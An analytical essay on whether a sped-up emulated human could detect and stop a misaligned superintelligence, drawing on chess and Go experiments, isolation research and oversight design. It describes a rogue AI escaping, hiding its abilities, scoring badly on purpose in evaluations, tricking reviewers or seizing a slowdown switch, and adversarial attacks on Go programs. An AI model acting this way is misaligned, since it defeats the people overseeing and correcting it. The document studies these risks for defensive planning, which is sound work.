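If an ordinary person has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem in a day, someone thinking 1,000 times faster has a 63% chance of solving it in a day and a 99% chance in five days. But if the ordinary person's chance is zero, more attempts don't help. People who doubt that speed can replace ability often give the example of chimpanzees, which would not work out the theory of relativity even in a million years. The calculation also overestimates a single thinker's chances because it treats each day's attempt as independent, when someone who misunderstands a problem today will probably misunderstand it tomorrow. And it assumes that the defender can tell which attempt succeeded.

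### Half a billion years in three days

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is about what fast and clever people could do with very little information. In its world the average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One day, stars start to brighten or dim, one every second. Scientists record the changes as ones and zeros, and after about six weeks they have a grid of about four million digits, at which point the stars stop changing for ten years.

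Physicists and cryptographers spend the decade studying that one grid and develop two theories. One is that the grid is a flattened picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it shows a cellular automaton, a computation in which simple rules update the cells of a grid. When a second grid begins to arrive, its first 128 bits fit the picture theory and none of the leading automaton theories. After the third grid, the scientists understand how the objects move well enough that later grids rarely surprise them.

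The scientists' world turns out to be a simulation run by slower and less intelligent aliens. The simulated people study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people, a speed-up of about 60 billion times.

Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. In theory, one more bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and he thinks human science is nowhere near that limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

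If he is right, the defender could learn more from scarce evidence about the rival than most people would expect. For example, finding one compromised computer among a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Someone with time to plan could number the computers in binary and ask all 20 questions at once, instead of waiting for each answer before choosing the next, but no amount of thought would reduce the number of questions to ten.

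But the winners in the story are more like the rival than the defender. They are smarter than the aliens as well as faster, and there are so many of them that a hundred million people take turns on the small team that carries out the last part of the plan. The defender is one person, who at 1,000 times normal speed would get about eight years of thinking from the aliens' three days. Yudkowsky also made up the ending, so it isn't evidence that such a plan would work. Even in the story, the world's best minds could not choose between two theories in ten years, until they got about two minutes of new data. A defender with two theories about what the rival wants could get stuck in the same way.

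### Chess against a stronger player

Games allow actual measurements. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large a handicap would let an amateur beat Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any human. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. Titotal's rating was about 1,100 and Stockfish's about 3,549, which implies that titotal had a one in 1.3 million chance of winning without a handicap.

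Titotal then took pieces away from Stockfish. Titotal lost every game when Stockfish started without a knight. When it started without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. Stockfish won about half the games without both bishops, and only one in ten without its queen. Titotal avoided risks and exchanged pieces whenever possible, which made the extra material count for more and left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

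A big enough advantage of another kind can therefore outweigh an enormous gap in skill, but the result depends heavily on the opponent. Stockfish chooses its moves as if the other player will always find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Developers have since built LeelaQueenOdds, a program trained to play without its queen against a model of strong human players. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that a person would need a Lichess blitz rating of about 2,550 to break even with it. Titotal's rating was 1,200. A superintelligent rival would presumably also take human weaknesses into account.

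LeelaQueenOdds's ratings hint at how much extra thinking time helps, though none of this evidence measures it directly. The bot is rated about 2,000 in slow games and 2,900 in fast ones, presumably because people blunder less when they have time to check their moves. A player rated 900 points above an opponent normally wins almost every game. The comparison is rough because Lichess rates fast and slow games separately.

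Extra time helps a chess player only up to a point. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* separates fast mechanisms, such as recognising a familiar kind of position, from slow ones, such as searching through possible moves and replies. More time allows more search, but it helps less when a player doesn't recognise the danger in a position and spends the extra hour examining the wrong moves. The defender could spend subjective years learning to recognise more, as chess players do. But chess players learn from huge collections of recorded games, and no such collection exists for contests with superintelligences.

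### When the game does not wait

Chess players take turns, so a fast thinker can't make extra moves. The strategy video game StarCraft II runs continuously, and one experimenter used it to test how much being slow hurts a strong player. The player was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model that read written summaries of the game and replied with orders. In earlier tests, the game paused for each reply, and the model won 11 of 20 games against a built-in opponent on a hard setting. When the experimenter let the game keep running, the model won none.

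The experimenter then switched to the easiest built-in opponent, a simple program that follows fixed rules, and added delays to the model's replies.

| Average time per reply | 6 s | 12 s | 18 s | 25 s | 31 s | 37 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won by the language model, out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The model's orders remained mostly sensible even when it was losing. In one game it correctly reported that it had plenty of money and too few buildings for training soldiers, but the opponent was destroying its bases faster than the model could rebuild them.

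A sixfold slowdown was enough to make a capable player lose every game to a very simple one. This is encouraging for the defender, because current designs for brain emulation suggest a speed-up of about fivefold. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the model had never practised playing slowly. A player who had might build automatic defences and concentrate on long-term planning. The sample was also small, at ten games per setting. Finally, only relative speed matters, so the defender's advantage would disappear completely if human-level AI thinks about five times as fast as a person, as forecast.

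### The amateur who beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The program AlphaGo won a milestone match against a human in 2016, and later programs became much stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play KataGo, which did not learn from the games.

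The attacker first found a way to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked that trick and repeated the training, the attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training that used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. The attacker was otherwise a bad player and lost to human amateurs.

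Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with no computer help during play. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

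### What more thinking did for the program

KataGo looks ahead before each move, and researchers measure how much by counting "visits" to possible future positions. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo won 3% of its games against the attacker. With ten million, about 2,400 times as many, it won 28%, and each move takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo misjudged positions with rings, and looking further ahead with the same faulty judgement only partly corrected this. The defender might have a similar problem, since a speed-up gives them more time but doesn't remove their blind spots.

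More thinking helps more when a player's judgement is weaker but has no such blind spot. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a program around a different type of neural network, which played worse than KataGo for the same amount of search. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move, and that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64. In ordinary play, then, roughly 500 times as much thinking made up for a clearly worse network. Go suits this unusually well because its rules are completely known, so a program can work out exactly what position any sequence of moves leads to. The defender has no equally exact way to predict how the rival, or the governments whose help they need, will respond.

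### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding positions with rings to the program's training. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. After the researchers trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

The same thing happened with later versions. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a new attacker that beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. Sixteen times as much thinking raised KataGo's chance of winning from 35% to 73%, a much larger gain than the original version got from 2,400 times as much. This suggests that extra thinking helps more once training has partly corrected the underlying judgement.

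Tseng and colleagues also had KataGo and an attacker take turns training against each other for nine rounds. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The program with the different type of network also lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, even at 65,536 visits. Each defence made attacks harder, but new attackers still found ways to win.

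The results are less favourable to attackers than they look, because learning to resist any one known attack took relatively little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. If the superintelligence survived a trick, it could probably learn to resist it quickly, and the sped-up person would have to find another.

### Would the rival hold still?

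The Go researchers ran their own copy of KataGo, which stayed the same however often it lost. They could test it on any position and play it as often as their computers allowed. A program found the flaw by playing a very large number of games, and a person then understood it well enough to use it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who used it had ever exploited the weakness. A sped-up player who only thought about KataGo might have missed it too.

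The defender could also have a fixed copy to study at length if the rival started as an ordinary AI product, since developers commonly release models whose internal settings don't change. Weaknesses found in a stored early version might survive in the escaped one. The original Go attacker, with no further training, beat two other superhuman programs in 3.5% and 6.1% of games and the program with the different network in 2.5%. Human experts who understood the idea did much better, using it to beat several other leading programs.

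An escaped rival, though, would have good reasons to change and to prevent anyone from experimenting on it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending Go programs by updating them while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, and a superintelligence could update itself in the same way. KataGo could not refuse a game or mislead the researchers, but a superintelligence could also hide its abilities from anyone studying it, as the people in Yudkowsky's story do when they pretend to be stupid.

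### How far above people could the rival be?

If the rival's judgement is only somewhat better than a human's, hundreds of times as much thinking might close the gap, as it did between the two Go networks. If the gap is more like the one between people and chimpanzees, more thinking won't close it. *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the danger, argues that AI has no reason to stop near human ability. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from no knowledge of the game to playing far better than any person. Evolution has had little time to improve human reasoning, and the width of the birth canal limits brain size. But a company can build a bigger AI by connecting more chips, and the AI may be able to redesign itself.

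Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and AI hardware, disputes part of this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He thinks the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where a design can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell replies that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. Cutting that energy a millionfold would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he thinks is too little for ordinary circuits to do the same work reliably. Hypothetical "reversible" computers might need less, but he expects them to be much worse in other ways, such as size or tolerance of errors.

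He also interprets the history of Go differently. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, trained on 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than anyone could in a lifetime. In his view, it learned no more from each game than a person would. Go is also simple enough for a small network to master, so a victory there is weak evidence about tasks that require understanding the wider world.

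Cannell disputes the idea that an AI could rise far above people within days, without claiming that nothing can surpass a human. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ calculations and that each further level takes about ten times more. When he wrote, the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ calculations a day. On his higher estimate, an AI that seized all those chips would need ten days to get one level above human.

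That part of Cannell's argument has weakened as the number of chips has grown. At the same speed per chip, the 40 million chips forecast for the end of 2026 would complete the first step in about six hours and the next in two and a half days. The AI would still have to take over all the world's chips and make them work together efficiently, which Cannell thinks is unlikely.

MIRI could be right about how far AI will eventually go, and Cannell could still be right that it won't get there in a few days. The defender needs the rival to stay near human ability only for the months it takes to stop it, and Cannell's view makes that more likely. Neither side says how much thinking time a person would need to make up for one of Cannell's levels.

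### When speed is enough

Speed can make up for lower ability if the rival stays the same long enough for the defender to study it, if ordinary human reasoning can reach a solution, and if the defender can check that solution before relying on it.

Whether a rival stays unchanged for long enough to study depends partly on the speed-up. At 1,000 times normal speed, a rival that changes once a week stays the same for what feels to the defender like 19 years. But the defender can't experiment any faster than the rival responds. If each response takes a second, the defender gets about 600,000 responses in that week, as would anyone else with the same connection. Running several copies of the rival in parallel would help the defender more than thinking even faster.

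People could have found the ring trick by ordinary reasoning, because they could understand and use it once they had seen it. They might also be able to find a mistake in the software that keeps the rival out of a computer system this way. But ordinary reasoning may not be enough to foresee the plans of a mind that thinks better than any human, in which case the chance of success per attempt could be zero.

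Testing plans matters because a thousand untested ones may leave the defender no better off than one. When titotal played against Stockfish, which was missing a rook, the chance of winning was about 2% per game. That gives a 64% chance of at least one win in 50 games. If an opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, a player with a private copy of it could practise until they won, then repeat the winning moves in the real game. If the opponent had changed since the practice games, the chance would be about 2% again, and the defender may get only one attempt.

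## How far one person can safely be enhanced

If the defender gets only one attempt, enhancing them beforehand could improve their chances. More speed would give them longer to look for mistakes in the plan. Self-modification, which for an emulation means editing the software it runs on, might remove blind spots that extra time would not. But each enhancement also makes the defender harder for anyone else to stop, and if they became dangerous themselves, the world would have gained little from stopping the superintelligence.

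Enhancing a defender could go wrong in three ways, each with a different cause. The defender could break down mentally from the isolation. Their values could change from what they were when people chose them for the role, either over a long subjective life or through self-modification. Or they could stay sane, keep their old values and use their new abilities to take power. Comfortable surroundings might prevent a breakdown, but they wouldn't restrain a sane person who wants power.

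In the 24-month plan, an 18-fold speed-up was just enough to meet a seven-month deadline, and much higher speeds added little. But the risks keep growing with speed, because a faster defender can experience more time each day and so has longer to outplan their supervisors. This favours the lowest speed that meets the deadline and still leaves time for safety checks.

### Five hundred years of waiting

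At 1,000 times normal speed, a defender listening to someone speak at 150 words a minute would hear one word about every seven minutes. An hour-long call would last about 42 subjective days, and the six months of waiting in the plan would last 500 years. Writing would be easier to bear than talking. A friend who took five minutes to answer a message would seem to take three and a half days, about as long as a letter takes to arrive. The defender would also have books and whatever surroundings their computers could simulate. Their isolation would be milder than a prisoner's, but it could last many times longer than a human life.

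Nobody has studied isolation on that scale. The nearest evidence comes from prisons, polar stations and simulated space missions.

Solitary confinement usually means spending 22 to 24 hours a day alone in a cell. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies covering 382,440 prisoners, about 23% of whom had been in solitary. In the five studies that allowed a comparison of symptoms, with 4,517 people, those who had been in solitary scored 0.45 standard deviations worse than other prisoners, so the typical one was worse off than about two-thirds of the comparison group. One large study found that prisoners who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as others to die by suicide within a year of release. Two small studies that tracked prisoners' moods had conflicting results. Isolated prisoners improved over two months in one, but in the other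 they stayed depressed for up to three months while the comparison group recovered.

Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, looked only at solitary confinement used as punishment. In one strong study of 134,188 people in New York's local jails, the odds of self-harm were about ten times higher for those who had been in solitary. Several other studies were small and did not control for differences between the groups. This matters because prisons punish people with mental disorders this way somewhat more often than other prisoners, so some of the distress may have come before the confinement.

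According to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, almost every study of involuntary isolation lasting ten days or more has found psychological harm. Anxiety comes first and lasts one to three weeks, and dejection follows after four to six weeks. A defender who reacted as badly as prisoners do would become dejected during a single hour-long call, because the call would feel like weeks. But the defender would presumably be a volunteer. Religious recluses also choose isolation, and some accounts claim that it benefits them.

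The Spanish athlete Beatriz Flamini also chose isolation. She spent 500 days alone in a cave, where she read 60 novels and stopped counting the days after the 65th, according to Science Times' *50-Year-Old Woman Loses All Concept of Time While Inside 230-Foot Deep Cave* (2023). Scientific American's *Did Time Tick Slower for a Woman Who Spent 500 Days Alone* reports that she came out cheerful and said she had thought she had more time to finish her book. Her case shows that one person can do this, but volunteers for such isolation are unlikely to be typical.

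### Small crews in sealed rooms

The most useful evidence for the defender is probably Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars in which six healthy men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days. They had trained together, and messages to and from mission control took longer as the imaginary spacecraft moved away. Basner, Dinges and colleagues tested the crew every week and tracked their sleep throughout (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014).

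Nobody left early, and the crew's average scores for mood and alertness were good, but individuals differed widely. Only two of the six showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress. One man reported some depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks, though mostly below the threshold for mild depression. Another developed insomnia that grew worse and made him less alert, and the sleep schedules of two more drifted away from the rest of the crew's. These differences appeared early and lasted, so a much shorter trial might identify people who would cope badly.

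The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight among themselves. A defender could come to resent slow supervisors in the same way. Self-reports may also be unreliable. The man who reported depression had scored lowest on a pre-mission test of how much people want to make a good impression, so the others may have felt worse than they said.

Antarctic winters produce similar problems. In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, scores on standard scales of depression and anxiety did not change over the winter, but the share of people who saw at least moderate personal conflict in their team rose from 29.6% in the first month to 73.0% in the sixth. Long stays may also have physical effects. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* reports that the dentate gyrus, a region involved in forming memories, shrank by about 7% in people who spent 14 months at Germany's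 Neumayer III station. The exact figure is unreliable because the comparison group had only nine people, according to the Max Planck Society's *How extreme environmental conditions affect the human brain*. An emulation accurate enough to learn might undergo the same kind of change, unless its simulated surroundings were rich enough to prevent it.

All these stays are short compared with the defender's isolation. Most laboratory studies of isolation last less than 60 days, according to *Brains in space*. The United Nations' Mandela Rules for the treatment of prisoners prohibit prolonged solitary confinement, defined as more than 15 consecutive days, according to *Human rights approaches to suicide in prison*. Prisons often hold people in solitary for much longer. *Shrinking the footprint of the criminal legal system* reports that of the roughly 48,000 people in solitary confinement in 2021,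 a tenth had been there for three years, and that some stays last decades.

| Period of isolation | Length for the person | Calendar time at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit under the Mandela Rules | 15 days | 22 minutes |
| Upper end of most laboratory studies | 60 days | 86 minutes |
| Stay at Neumayer III | 14 months | 10 hours |
| Flamini's cave | 500 days | 12 hours |
| Mars-500 | 520 days | 12.5 hours |
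| Long solitary confinement | 3 years | 26 hours |
| The defender's waiting | 500 years | 6 months |

Five hundred years is about 350 times as long as Mars-500. We can't tell from these studies whether a mind would adapt over that time, collapse, or run out of room for new memories.

### Slowing down to wait

The defender can avoid subjective centuries of waiting by returning to normal speed when it has nothing else to do, or its operators can pause it. It then experiences only the 18 subjective months of thinking that the plan requires, plus up to six months of waiting. This doesn't delay the plan, because the wait takes the same calendar time however fast the emulation runs.

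Eighteen subjective months of fast thinking is only slightly longer than Mars-500 or Flamini's stay in the cave, and the defender could take breaks. At 1,000 times normal speed, a subjective month lasts about 44 minutes. The defender could spend a day at normal speed with friends after each month of thinking until all 18 were done. The 17 breaks would add 17 days, which would fit within a seven-month deadline but not a six-and-a-half-month one.

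A defender who slows down loses the extra preparation time that a long wait would otherwise provide, and the days that a fast mind would have to consider an attack lasting a few minutes. They also depend on an alarm to restore their speed. A program could do this as soon as a message arrived, but it might not recognise an unfamiliar kind of attack. Even so, slowing down is the better choice if 500 years of extra preparation might destroy the defender.

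### Would the defender still want the same things?

A defender who coped well could still end up with different values. People's values change over an ordinary lifetime, and nobody knows how much they would change over several. If each change were as likely to undo earlier ones as to add to them, the typical distance from the starting point would grow with the square root of subjective time. A defender who never slowed down would experience 500 years, about 333 times the 18 months experienced by one who did, and so would drift about 18 times as far. If every change went in the same direction, the defender would drift about 333 times as far. Such steady drift seems plausible for somebody who thinks about a single enemy all day and hardly talks to anyone.

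Optimists reply that adults' values are fairly stable, and that people mostly approve of how theirs have changed. But people judge those changes by the values they have now. A better test is whether their earlier selves would have agreed. An emulation's operators could run this test by saving a copy of the defender on the first day, then later running it at normal speed and showing it the latest plan. This might take a day or two of calendar time, and it could produce false alarms, since the earlier copy might reject a good idea that took the defender a year to understand.

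Self-modification could change values much faster, and by accident. A defender who struggled with the isolation might want to reduce their capacity for loneliness. If the same parts of the brain make people care about each other, the edit could leave the defender calmer and more ruthless. Researchers don't understand the brain well enough to rule this out. Small errors in the emulation could do similar damage even if nobody edited anything.

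If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that the hope that modestly enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives comes with conditions: the people should be visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is reasonable to fear a power grab. They also envision a large group of researchers with years or decades to work. The defender could be altruistic and supported by a good institution, but would be alone, in a hurry, and enhanced far more than modestly.

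### A sane person with too much power

Keeping ordinary human motives may not be enough to make an enhanced person safe. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, distinguishes having human desires from caring about what other humans desire. Stalin had human desires, but that did little to help the people of the Soviet Union. Most people have a conscience, but societies still need locks and police, which work because nobody is far more capable than everybody else. According to the essay, even a very moral person whom such measures could no longer restrain could become an autocrat who manages everyone's lives for their own good.

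The defender's mission would make it easier to take over, because finding and stopping the misaligned AI may require access to private networks and the authority to shut down computers in many countries. The defender might also have reasons to keep these powers afterwards. According to the essay, dictators almost never retire because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. Someone who had broken into companies' systems to save the world might similarly worry about prosecution or revenge.

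Copying would add to the danger. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that one emulated person on fast hardware could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and humanity could probably not keep up with them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing a country has so far required many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. A small group with advanced AI might replace those people with systems that obey only the group's leaders. An enhanced defender able to do the work of thousands would also need less cooperation from others.

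The defender still depends on others for evidence, permission and physical work. This slows the plan, but it also gives other people six months to refuse. A defender who bypassed them would finish sooner and be much more dangerous.

The remedy in *3. Uploading* is a legal system run by an aligned superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation. This cannot help here, because anyone who had an aligned superintelligence would use it, rather than an enhanced human, to stop the misaligned one. One reader of the essay suggests that researchers with full access to an emulated brain could experiment on it, edit it and monitor it until it was better aligned than any artificial network. The reader concedes that this would mean enslaving something close to a person, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. The proposal also assumes that the researchers know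 which changes make someone trustworthy.

### Whom to emulate first

If nobody can make a person trustworthy after the scan, the choice of person matters more. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a selection process based partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts. Candidates would be volunteers from around the world, aged 21 to 65. They would be satisfied with their lives, motivated more by concern for others than by power, friendly and averse to conflict. The process would exclude people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. It would also exclude the research team and its relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

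Selection would have three stages. The first would be a widely advertised application with an essay and a plain account of the risks. The second would be a set of personality and values tests, made tedious enough to put off people with only a passing interest. In the third, the remaining candidates would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could manage. This last stage would be the most valuable, because an ambitious person can fake a questionnaire more easily than months of daily behaviour. It would also give candidates time to withdraw.

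Some of these criteria suit the defender badly. Someone who avoids conflict might hesitate to confront the rival, or give in to a government that was making a mistake. Feygin and colleagues want the first emulated person to have experience in AI research, but many of the best-qualified people might be ineligible because they work on the project. Selection can remove obviously bad candidates, but past behaviour is limited evidence of how the rest would act in a position no human has occupied, with far more power than they have ever held.

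All this has to happen before the emergency. NASA's programme for new astronauts included about a year of initial training, so a defender selected that way after the rival appeared would miss a seven-month deadline.

### Several people instead of one

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to emulate a team of AI safety researchers at once, so that the others could respond if one behaved badly. Other supporters of emulation suggest starting with more than ten people, who would enforce rules on one another much as people do now. A group would also solve much of the isolation problem, because its members could talk to each other at a normal conversational pace, however fast they all ran. Their discussions would take almost no calendar time.

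Whether a group of defenders is safer than one depends on how much damage a single member can do alone. Suppose each of ten people has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that a majority do is about 1 in 7,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a single defender. But the chance that at least one does is 65%. If any member could escape to other computers and make copies of themself, ten people would be much riskier than one. A group is safer only if major actions need several members' consent and the hardware enforces this.

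The calculation also assumes that the members go wrong independently. People who run on the same flawed emulation software and spend years discussing the same problem might all go wrong together. Ten copies of one person would be even more likely to do so, since they would start with the same weaknesses.

Critics object that fast emulations would drift apart from each other and from their originals, because each would have so many experiences the others lacked. If each emulation's values drifted randomly and independently, two of them would typically end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from where they started. Some disagreement is useful because it makes a conspiracy harder, but too much would stop the group from acting. Among Antarctic crews, conflict rose in only six months. Regular breaks at normal speed would help a group for the same reason they would help one person.

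A team that insists on staying recognisably human could also lose to one that rebuilds its minds for performance, with far larger working memories or the ability to split and merge. Rules might hold back other human teams, but a misaligned AI would presumably not accept them, so the defenders' only protection against it is to act before it gets too far ahead.

Ten emulations would need about 200,000 of the AI chips discussed earlier, or 0.5% of the number forecast for the end of 2026. A frightened government could afford that, though scanning ten brains would also take more time or more microscopes.

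### Raising the speed in steps

A cautious project would double the defender's speed, test them, and double it again only if they passed. Reaching 41 times normal speed takes six such steps, the last smaller than a doubling. If each test lasts three subjective months, the first takes a month and a half of calendar time, the second about three weeks, and the whole series just under three months. Starting at eight times normal speed would cut the total to about three weeks but would make the first jump much larger.

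The three-month test length is based on Mars-500, where most problems appeared early. The method assumes that a person who copes at one speed will probably cope at twice that speed, and that they will behave the same when they know they aren't being tested. It would detect insomnia or depression more reliably than ambition, since someone who planned to seize power would have good reason to pass. If the defender failed, the operators could return to an earlier copy, but they would have to pause or delete a person who had lived for months since that copy was made. The defender would also spend 18 subjective months in testing before the real work began.

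Forbidding self-modification adds no calendar time and makes each test more informative, because the person who passes is still the same kind of mind at the next step. But it also limits the defender's ability. An unmodified defender will fail if the rival's judgement is so much better than a human's that no amount of human thinking can compensate. The project would also have to enforce the rule, letting the defender write ordinary software but not change the emulation, and the defender would have subjective months to look for a way around the barrier.

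### Can slow people supervise a fast one?

At 1,000 times normal speed, reviewers who checked once an hour would see the defender about once every six subjective weeks. Even monthly questionnaires in Antarctica can miss short, acute episodes, according to *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*. If a reviewer hesitated for ten minutes before slowing the defender down, the defender would gain about another subjective week.

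It would be safer to make normal speed the default. The hardware could run fast for one subjective month, then return to normal speed until the reviewers approved another. They could interview the defender during the break, when the defender would not have six subjective weeks to compose each answer. With a seven-month deadline, 17 one-day breaks leave about 13 days for thinking, which raises the minimum speed from 18 to about 41 times normal. Reviewers working in shifts would then have roughly 80 minutes for each day of the defender's thinking.

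Whether human review is enough depends on what the reviewers have to check. If the defender claims to have found a software flaw, an engineer can test the claim in minutes. If the defender recommends that a government hand over control of its data centres, the reviewers have to judge motives and consequences, and a dishonest defender could have spent weeks making a bad argument persuasive. Reading the emulation's memory would not settle this, because a complete record of billions of neurons doesn't show what a person intends. The reviewers could refuse any proposal they couldn't understand, but they would then lose the ideas they needed a faster mind to produce.

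The defender could agree in advance to let the reviewers slow them down at any time. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a contract signed by the original person would bind an emulation that never signed it. The agreement also depends on the reviewers' control of the hardware, and it fails if the defender can run somewhere else. A rival AI could disable the defender, its main opponent, without fighting them, by tricking the reviewers or taking over the slowdown switch. Having several reviewers in different places, each with a separate channel, would make that harder but would also slow every decision.

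To fit in one week-long suspension for a false alarm as well as the breaks, the defender would have to think roughly 85 times faster than normal. Some extra speed therefore makes the project safer, because it leaves time for the checks. Above 85, even unlimited speed would save less than a week, while the reviewers would find it increasingly hard to keep up. These figures depend on 18 months of thought being enough. If the problem needs ten times as much, the necessary speeds rise tenfold, and the defender would experience 15 years of thinking.

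## Finding the agent before it is dangerous

The 18 months of thinking in the example plan are no use until the defender has identified a rival. Before acting, the defender has to establish that the rival exists and is misaligned, where it runs, and how close it is to the danger threshold. The plan allowed two months of waiting for this evidence, but that figure was a guess.

Thinking faster helps the defender draw conclusions from existing records, but it doesn't provide records that nobody kept or that a company refuses to share. Other people would hold most of the evidence about a hidden AI project, so how long the defender has to wait for it depends heavily on which records the defender can access at the start.

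### What the evidence could be

A large project leaves traces because it needs chips, electricity and staff. A company might buy far more computing power than its products could use, or several researchers might stop publishing and change employers in the same month. Each clue is weak and probably has an innocent explanation. Connecting hundreds of them mostly takes reading and reasoning, so a sped-up person could be very good at it. But an inspector could count every chip in a data centre and still not know whether they were running a chatbot or the misaligned agent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

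To find where the rival is running, a defender needs network logs and account records, most of which belong to private companies. The rival may have copies in several places or reach its victims through other people's machines. A defender with time to plan could choose the questions that narrow the search fastest, as in the earlier example of the compromised computer, but would still need the owners of the records to answer them.

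To establish that an agent is misaligned, investigators can look at its behaviour in tests and outside them, and read its reasoning if it reasons in words. But bad behaviour may be rare or appear only under some conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often the company's models break into computer infrastructure during a cybersecurity exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

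If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If other conditions reduce the rate to 0.01%, they need about 30,000. A fast thinker might work out which conditions are most likely to trigger the behaviour, but somebody still has to run the tests.

Seeing an agent misbehave doesn't explain why it did so. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders looking for the cause would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A sped-up person could read the transcripts quickly, but only after the company had handed them over.

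The distance to the danger threshold is probably the hardest thing to establish. One plausible error in METR's time horizons can turn seven months into little more than two, and Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI ability as generally imprecise and often wrong. A misaligned agent could also score badly on purpose, and the defender might then spend subjective months analysing misleading scores.

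### A brain in a box in a basement

Nearly all of this evidence would be missing if Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, is right about how superintelligence will arise. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet, and to start as a "brain in a box in a basement".

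Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all carry out more or less the same learning method. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and computers, which evolution had not prepared them for. He concludes that a very general learning method exists and that AI researchers haven't found it.

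Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about one gaming graphics card, both to run and to train. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain is roughly what one high-end AI chip can do, so the guess about running the AI isn't outlandish. The guess about training it from scratch on so little hardware is much bolder, and it rests largely on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes.

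If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could build a superintelligence once the method was known. Knowing what every giant data centre was running would help governments only slightly. He expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions. Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years, a team too small to notice in employment statistics.

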